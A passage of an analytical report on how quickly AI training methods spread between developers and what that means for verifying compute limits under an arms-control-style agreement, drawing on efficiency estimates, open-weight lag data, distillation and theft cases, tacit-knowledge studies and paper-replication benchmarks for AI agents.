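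The experiment probably overstates the importance of data for large models, since Mohri and colleagues found that filtering helps less as compute grows. Patel and Han add that many changes to model design serve to keep a run on a hundred thousand chips from breaking down, not to save operations, so a test on small models can't show their value.

In one well-documented case, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes roughly splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for running the chips more efficiently and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they suggest that software improvements cut the cost about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, with better data contributing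 the most.

Data still counts as software for an inspector's purposes, because a filtered dataset is as easy to copy as any other file. But when the gain comes from distillation, an inspector who counts chips could in principle detect the training of the larger model, which may have happened at another company or in another country. Purchases of data from specialist suppliers might also leave traces.

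### From $10^{24}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP

Suppose a dangerous capability takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today and an agreement monitors every training run above $10^{22}$, figures close to those in some treaty proposals. That is the difference between a month on 1,000 H100s and about five weeks on a single eight-chip server. If software progress cuts the compute requirement by a factor of $r$ each year, the capability drops below the monitoring line after

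$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}\ \text{years}.$$

| Estimate | What it covers | Rate a year | Years until unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han (2026) | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.57× | 10.2 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, current revision | Selected innovations, extrapolated | 2.1× | 6.2 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 |
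| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability scores against compute | 6× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Anson Ho's best guess, all training | 10× | 2.0 |
| MIRI (2025), median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.7 |
| MIRI (2025), weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.1 |

Negotiating and ratifying an agreement could easily take longer than the times in the last few rows. Anson Ho's interval alone gives a range of 6.6 years, at 2 times a year, to 1.2 years, at 50 times a year.

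I think the slowest estimates are too slow for this purpose, because they leave out post-training and distillation, both of which a covert project could use. The fastest are probably too fast for a world with an agreement in force, because they cover years when developers trained ever larger models and others could learn from the outputs. A cap on training would leave fewer such models to learn from, and there would be fewer published methods if research also slowed. The covert project would also gain less from methods like the transformer, because it would use smaller training runs, where their advantage is smaller. The hundredfold reduction would take 7.2 years with Forethought's doubling time of 13 months at fixed compute.

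Barnett thinks the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, they would have to lower it tenfold every year to keep covering the same capability. Each reduction would extend inspections to smaller clusters, most of them doing harmless work, and make inspections more expensive. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable eventually, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

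### What an inspector could learn from the remainder

Suppose a developer declares the compute behind each new model and lets inspectors test the model. If a model performed as well as one built a year earlier with ten times as much compute, that would be unremarkable, because Anson Ho's central guess for a year of ordinary software progress is a tenfold gain. Even a 40-fold gain would be within the 80% interval. An inspector would have reason to investigate a several-hundred-fold jump, but most of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue were worth far less than that, and a developer could combine many of them without standing out.

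Tracking many models together might reveal a smaller change. Ho and colleagues simulated AI capabilities suddenly improving twice as fast, and their method detected the change within two to three months under realistic conditions. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct. On actual data, the method estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just below the threshold of 2 for an alarm. Even a correct alarm would show only that capabilities were improving faster, which could be due to more compute.

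*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what an inspector would need. It uses about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the highest benchmark score that developers could normally reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, then checks whether later models beat that limit. The limit hardly moved on four of six tasks, but it kept rising in mathematical reasoning. An inspector using this method could detect a broad shift in one area, but would have seen very little change on those four tasks, even though developers changed their recipes many times in those years.

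The calculation also can't distinguish a better method from hidden chips. If a developer declares $10^{25}$ FLOP but used $5 \times 10^{25}$, the undeclared compute looks like a fivefold software gain. An inspector might want to investigate in either case, but would need another way to find the true compute before learning anything about software. A covert project declares no compute and publishes no scores, so the calculation can't be done at all.

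## Observed catching up: how fast methods spread between developers

If methods are very easy to copy, developers who are behind ought to catch up quickly, even if they can't afford the leaders' research. Since 2023 the best of them have mostly stayed within a year of the leaders, and often within a few months. It is hard to say how much of this is due to copied methods, because a developer can also catch up by training on a rival's outputs or by tuning its model to the tests.

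### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models of any kind. It gives each model one score that combines many benchmarks. On this scale GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. For each day $t$, take the best open-weight score so far, $O(t)$, and find the last day $s$ on which the frontier score $F(s)$ was no higher. The lag is the time between those two days:

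$$L(t) = t - \max\{s : F(s) \le O(t)\}$$

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a score of 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, which makes the average lag over all days higher than the average lag on release dates.

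The scores are uncertain, so a small difference between two models may mean nothing. To account for this, Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as matching an older frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under this generous rule, the average lag for early 2026 is four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher outright.

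| Who is behind | Period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, generous rule | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, generous rule | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, strict rule | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Chinese models, compared with American ones | since 2023 | 7 months |
| Open-weight models on public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
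| Open-weight models on private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The 3-month figure comes from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which has also estimated how far Chinese models lag. Chinese companies have made most of the leading open-weight models since mid-2024, but they were well behind Meta before that, which raises their average lag.

The last two rows instead measure the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it, on each of 17 benchmarks. The lag is almost twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance, as on public ones. The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more to the public tests, intentionally or not. Part of the difference may also be an artefact, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies,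 and a badly configured host lowers the score. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since.

All these figures compare released models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sometimes hold back their most capable ones, so their lead over the followers is probably longer than the table shows.

### Papers, weights and people

Methods clearly spread between developers through publication. In 2024 DeepSeek described a design called multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. Moonshot used the same design in Kimi K2 a year later. Open weights share more than a paper does, because anyone who downloads them gets the trained model as well as its design.

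How much developers can learn from each other's publications and open models depends on company policy, which can change. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. Meta's chief executive wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but the company has since moved towards closed ones. Publication also helps the leading developers. Anson Ho points out in an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature and can study a rival's open model as easily as anyone.

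Methods also spread when staff change employers. The most prominent case is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Other researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI. An engineer who moves can also bring skills that nobody has written down.

Higher pay, however, draws researchers to the leading developers. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes therefore probably spread methods faster among the rich American laboratories than from those laboratories to China.

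### Knowing that it can be done

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, 130 days later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and o1 perhaps ten times as much, though the o1 figure is little better than a guess. Several other developers had reasoning models within months. Ho passes on a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the idea.

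Ho compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory has succeeded, the others know the goal is reachable and put their effort into it. A company that releases a product shows others that the goal is reachable, even if it publishes nothing.

A better documented example comes from biology. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs, but at first gave only an outline of how it worked. A small academic team that knew only the model's general structure built RoseTTAFold within seven months, and both groups published on the same day in July 2021. RoseTTAFold averaged about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90% on a standard measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one.

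The outline was enough to reproduce most of the result, but the missing details also mattered. Training RoseTTAFold took four weeks on 64 chips. Those chips would have drawn about 20 kilowatts, too little to give an outsider reason to notice.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation lets a follower reproduce a leader's abilities without learning how the leader trained the original model. The follower's scores still improve as if it had learned something about the leader's training methods.

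DeepSeek tested how much of R1's ability could be transferred to other models by training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples written by R1. Those examples contain roughly 4 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the amount of text Meta used to train Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
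| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model kept most of its teacher's ability, while the smallest lost more than half. Ho calls this and similar evidence patchy, but guesses from it that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by more for a narrow one. A distilled model may also do worse on tasks that the benchmarks don't cover. Good reasoning usually takes a lot of reinforcement learning in addition to distillation, and the follower has to do that on its own chips.

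Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

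China rejected the charge the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". A commerce ministry spokesperson instead described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the foreign ministry did not address any allegations about particular companies.

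The two governments disagree less about distillation than they appear to. The American agencies also call it legitimate and useful, but they object to its scale and to breaches of the American companies' terms of use.

Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of that September. The original V3 and R1 appeared in December 2024 and January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek has since released updated versions, including V3.2 in December 2025, so the allegation may be right about those versions even if its dates are wrong. It could explain how DeepSeek first caught up with o1 only through the few older models on the list, such as GPT-4o.

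Anthropic had earlier made its own accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for its Qwen experiments.

### Theft

The best documented theft of AI methods was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the evidence at his trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors said he had told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's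 technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Police arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began.

A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. On 20 August, a federal judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted him of espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found that the evidence didn't prove he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The US State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four investment entities in October. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret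 theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

Two thousand pages of text come to about 6 megabytes, which a fast connection can send in a twentieth of a second. Ding, an engineer whom a judge considers disorganised, kept copying material for almost a year. A more careful thief might have done better, so this case gives little reassurance about the ones that never reached a court. The case also proves only that Ding took the material. Building a competitive system from it would have required chips and experienced people.

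In a second case, OpenAI found a "sophisticated recording device" in one of its San Francisco offices on or around 30 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, states that the authorities have charged an OpenAI engineer with installing it to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. No court has ruled on the charge. If it is true, the device exposed the engineer, whereas someone who sat in the same meetings and remembered what people said would have left no physical evidence.

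### One model, several explanations

Ho treats the wave of reasoning models after o1, including DeepSeek's R1, as evidence that laboratories can reconstruct a rival's breakthrough from public hints. The American security agencies treat R1 as a product of distillation. Both accounts could be partly right, and R1 would appear at the same place on a chart of capabilities either way.

Copying and independent discovery produce the same result, which is also why the material balance failed in the nuclear comparison. The leader may still have some evidence of which occurred, depending on how the method spread.

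| Route | What the leader can see | What the leader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and open weights | what it released | who uses it and how much it helps them |
| Staff who change employer | a resignation | what the person remembers and passes on |
| Distillation | requests to its servers | which models somebody trained on the answers |
| Theft | records of who opened or copied files, if it keeps them | copies it didn't log |
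| Independent rediscovery | nothing | everything |

Distillation leaves the best records because every answer has to come from the leader's own servers, which is probably why the American allegations concentrate on it. The other routes would lead to fewer accusations even if they mattered more, so the allegations don't show that distillation is the most important route.

Attribution remains hard even when the records are good, as a dispute in mathematics shows. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. They had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

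*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes both OpenAI and Buckmaster. OpenAI says its staff heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and set their agents to work on all that were still open. The agents had a solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. He writes that OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training.

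*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any connection from the start. But according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the company at first said it could not rule out that de-identified data derived from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. After an investigation, it said their recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (Research POP, 2026), which summarises a report in *Science*, adds that Buckmaster did not claim to have proof. It also describes a similar case in which a biologist had shared unpublished drafts with Claude before Anthropic announced a related discovery. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts.

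OpenAI's denial may well be correct, but outsiders have to take the company's word for it, even though the mathematicians knew what they had typed and OpenAI had the logs. To settle a similar question about a training method, an inspector would need to examine the training data and experiment records, and would usually have no complainant to say what to look for.

By its own account, OpenAI did get one piece of information from outside, the rumour that the problems might be solvable. Its agents solved them less than four days after the company heard it. The rumour alone doesn't explain this, since the model had also improved a great deal, but it changed what the company chose to attempt. No agreement could realistically stop such a rumour.

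### What a short lag can prove

The followers are only months behind the leaders despite having far fewer chips, which may suggest, but does not prove, that they are getting the leaders' methods. Ho notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to GPT-5's 150 from less than six months earlier. It used about a tenth of the training compute, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right.

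A rough calculation shows what such a disadvantage should cost. Suppose that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency by a factor of $r$, so that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of $5r$. A follower with $1/g$ of the leader's compute and methods that are $d$ years old is behind by a factor of $g \times r^d$ in effective compute. Its lag in years is then

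$$L = \frac{\ln g + d \ln r}{\ln 5r}.$$

The table uses a tenfold compute gap, $g = 10$, or 3.3 where the follower distils. This lower figure is based on the assumption that distillation reduces the gap by a factor of three, in line with Ho's "several-fold".

| The follower's position | Lag if $r = 3$ | Lag if $r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same methods as the leader | 10 months | 7 months |
| Methods three months old | 11 months | 9 months |
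| Methods a year old | 15 months | 14 months |
| Same methods, plus distillation | 5 months | 4 months |
| Methods a year old, plus distillation | 10 months | 11 months |

Open-weight models are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests. This is a shorter lag than the calculation gives even for a follower that learns every method immediately, so copied methods can't be the whole explanation. Either distillation or tuning to the benchmarks would explain the difference, but the scores don't show which is responsible.

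The private tests are a better guide because tuning affects them less. Their lag of 8 to 10 months fits a follower that gets the leader's methods after about three months and distils nothing. It fits almost as well with a follower that uses year-old methods and distils heavily. The difference matters to a government deciding what to restrict, because cutting off access to the leaders' models would add several months to the second follower's lag but do little to the first's.

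The calculation is crude because it assumes that software gains are equally useful at every scale and that the fivefold growth and tenfold gap are constant. The transformer and some other methods give a larger gain to developers with more compute. But without distillation, followers using year-old methods would be well over a year behind, and they are closer than that on every test in the earlier table. Either methods spread within months or distillation makes up for their slower spread.

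Ho doubts that copied methods explain most of the catching up. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a training run of perhaps three months to use it, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai also have large experiment budgets, which suggests that copying is not easy. Research on other industries also suggests modest effects. In one study Ho cites, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research by 10%. Ho concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several, but that followers are unlikely to close it completely.

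All these lags also come from years when companies published papers, released weights and sold access to their best models. An agreement could close some of those routes, and forecasters have tried to estimate how much would still leak. Closing them would do least to hinder rediscovery, since a developer needs to know only that somebody else has succeeded.

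## Case studies of tacit knowledge: when a written method is not enough

A developer that learns of a new AI method still has to get it working. In other fields that step has sometimes taken years, because people who followed the published instructions failed without knowing why. These cases are the best evidence against the idea that anyone can copy a method without effort.

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can say. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and a beginner who has read a good explanation still falls off. Collins (2001) credits Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have such "tacit knowledge". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who study technology, defining it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The difference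 between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters a great deal for AI, because unwritten knowledge can leak in one sentence unless it is the kind that people can only acquire through practice.

### A laser nobody could build from the article

The sociologist Harry Collins traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first operated in early 1968. The Canadians kept it classified until they announced it in 1970. The laser was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

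*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that by the summer of 1971, two government laboratories and five university departments in Britain had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique on. The British physicists could read journal articles, and some also had unpublished reports. Collins found nobody who had built the laser from written sources alone, though several people had tried. The laboratories that got it working had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken in someone who had worked there.

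In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a laser whose circuit diagram was correct but didn't show how long one wire should be. A builder with only the diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A builder who had visited another laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

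Even the laboratories with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. But another British laboratory had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

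Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough to let others do it. Another scientist answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer anything. Details such as that the wire has to be short, or that banister rail will do, can be passed on in one sentence once somebody knows them. The study shows that a published method can lack something essential without its readers noticing, but it is weaker evidence that the missing part can't be written down.

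Passing the skill on in person took a lot of time. One of the laser's inventors calculated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said that requests for lectures and conference talks halted his development programme for a full year.

### Designing bombs by judgement

In a 1995 study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing a nuclear bomb takes more than public physics. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, almost all of them American. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, assume that a state already knows how to design a bomb.

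The first designers of the atomic bomb badly underestimated the task. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, and many of the extra people worked on practical problems, such as how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles.

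By the 1980s nuclear weapon designers could simulate a nuclear explosion with programs of up to a million lines of code, but they said in interviews that even the best programs left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual energy released was within 25% of it. Designers needed judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust, or whether a scratch on a component mattered, and they checked that judgement against nuclear tests. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers. Another had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

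The interviewees also recalled the voluntary moratorium on testing that the United States observed for three years from 1958. During that time, people at the laboratories came to trust their calculations more, especially as senior colleagues left. A later test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons could in part be "uninvented". If nobody designed or built one for perhaps two generations, the people with the skill would die without passing it on. A state could still make a bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of the work even if it had the old drawings. Pakistan reportedly needed several years to master a proven design it had received from China. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and relevant computer programs, but still had no bomb in 1991, about fifteen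 years after its programme seems to have begun. A shortage of skilled people had set it back, as had an Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to push the claim too far. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible. Engineers could draw on some of the skills used in nuclear power and conventional explosives. And a state that wanted only a crude bomb might not need most of what the interviewees knew, since they had worked on sophisticated designs with little margin for error. Many interviewees also had a motive to stress how important testing was, because governments were discussing a test ban that would affect their work. But even the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered.

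Another reply is that designers can practise without nuclear tests. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos believe that supercomputer simulations and non-nuclear experiments can build and test designers' judgement as nuclear tests once did. Others dispute this. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that together would make disarmament harder to reverse, which is a more modest claim than that nuclear weapons could be uninvented.

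That modest version is easier to defend, and it may be enough for an arms agreement. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. If rebuilding takes years, other countries have more time to notice.

### What carries over to AI

Large training runs, like nuclear tests, are expensive, so few people have much experience of them, and their results sometimes contradict predictions made from smaller experiments. Choosing the wrong idea to test at that scale can tie up thousands of chips for weeks. A researcher who has seen many promising ideas fail probably chooses better than one who has only read about the successes.

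The job market suggests that companies value this experience and that published papers don't provide it. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. His figure may be unreliable because he was describing a competitor, but Epoch AI also says the richest laboratories pay "exorbitant amounts" for the best researchers and often poach them from each other.

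However, high pay doesn't prove the knowledge is tacit. If a researcher makes a $10 billion computing budget 1% more productive, that is worth $100 million whether or not the researcher can explain how. Some of the people hired may know secrets that would fit on one page. Arrow's paradox makes such secrets hard to buy, but a company can hire someone who knows them. The offers are therefore good evidence that individual people hold valuable knowledge, and an employer can count those people, who can't work in two places at once. The offers are much weaker evidence of how long those people would need to teach it to someone else.

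The strongest counterargument is that a copied program includes details that a circuit diagram leaves out. If the length of the capacitor's wire had been a setting in a training program, anyone who copied the program would have copied the right length, even if its author had never realised that it mattered. The argument is weaker when the copier has different chips or different versions of the supporting software, and it doesn't apply to someone who has only a written description.

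One British laboratory in Collins's study failed to build a TEA laser and bought one instead. Similarly, a developer that can't reproduce a training run can download an open-weight model.

Companies can also turn experience into code. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, 419 of them unexpected. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant manual intervention. Experienced engineers had to write that software, but a less experienced team with a copy would need far fewer such engineers.

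### Rebuilding AI research from the text

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 effort to reproduce machine learning results without the original code, in which 162 of 255 attempts (64%) succeeded. That is a much higher success rate than for the TEA laser, which nobody in Collins's study built from written sources alone.

More recent studies give the job to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs over many steps. The best-known test, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), uses 20 papers presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2024. An agent gets a paper and has to write all the code needed to reproduce its experiments. It may search the web but may not look at the authors' code. The testers then run the agent's program on a fresh machine, and a language model grades it against a checklist that one of the paper's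 authors helped write. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 items in total.

Some items ask whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. The score is a weighted average. Suppose that code has a weight of 2 and results a weight of 1, and that an agent gets 60% of the code items right but reproduces none of the results. Its score is

$$\frac{2 \times 60\% + 1 \times 0\%}{3} = 40\%.$$

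A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that the agent reproduced 40% of the papers, and it may not have fully reproduced any.

In April 2025 the best agent in the main test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. o1 led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

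Starace and colleagues had to supplement every paper with a note containing clarifications from its authors. Although the papers were among the conference's most highly rated, each left something unclear. The notes served the same purpose as the telephone calls in Collins's study, but because they are written down, one conversation with an author can now help every later reader.

By 2026 the scores had risen, though not dramatically. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, report 29.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 33.7% for their own system, a team of agents that all run on a model called GLM-5. These scores are only loosely comparable with those from 2025 because a different model did the grading. GLM-5 alone in a simple setup scored only 22.6%. Part of the team's advantage came from shared files in which the agents recorded their plans,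 failures and results. They were, in effect, writing down the kind of experience that a human researcher would carry in memory. Without those files, the team's score fell by 6.4 points.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested how much reproducing a paper's results depends on what its authors release. They chose 100 papers from a 2025 conference and asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each.

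| What the authors released | Share of papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Missing code clearly hurts, although the papers in the three groups may also differ in difficulty. More surprisingly, the best agent still failed on most of the papers in the top row, even though Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that everything needed was available. A lack of unwritten knowledge can't explain all of these failures. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed, and a common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four models was among the strongest available, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what agents could do in September 2026.

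Most copying wouldn't start from the hardest case anyway. Of the 687 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues' classifier fully checked, 77% had released code.

Stronger models have done better on a related test, FrontierCS 2. Researchers at Berkeley took 48 computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, leaving the rest of the program. Agents then had five hours and no internet access to write a replacement that worked better than the original (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The test suggests that keeping one clever component secret gives little protection once the rest is public. It doesn't show that the agents could have rebuilt the whole program, because the remaining code gave them a lot of help.

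The figure is much lower for PaperBenchX, where GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of 93 papers, according to *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The benchmark's tasks seem to come largely from natural science, where an agent may need to know whether a physical simulation is realistic, so it is weaker evidence about AI methods than the other tests.

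### Why capable agents weaken the barrier

Agents can supply some of the absorptive capacity that a team lacks, and they make failure cheaper. A physicist whose laser didn't work might lose months, while the average PaperBench attempt by Chen and colleagues' system with GLM-5 cost about $12. If an agent has a 15% chance of reproducing a paper and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

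$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\%.$$

An agent that misreads a paper once may well misread it again, so real attempts are not independent and the true figure is lower. But the copier can recognise a success by comparing the result with the number in the paper, which the original researchers couldn't do.

The skill of reproducing research can be stored in a file. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent trained to replicate papers. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not practised on. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 54 gigabytes, which would take about seven minutes to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. A copier would also need the other coding agents that Faraday relies on. Hughes notes that replication usually exposes details the paper left vague, and that filling them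 in takes the same kind of exploration as original research. An agent that learns to do this acquires some of the knowledge that Collins's physicists could get only by visiting each other.

This also makes AI harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons. A weapons designer's skill fades without practice and disappears when the designer dies, but a model's weights would still run on any suitable computer after a pause of forty years.

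For now, agents are much less reliable at some parts of the work than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from November, in which its agents handled 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but decide for themselves which results to trust. Weapons designers also had to decide how far to trust a simulation.

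### Which parts of a recipe need experienced people

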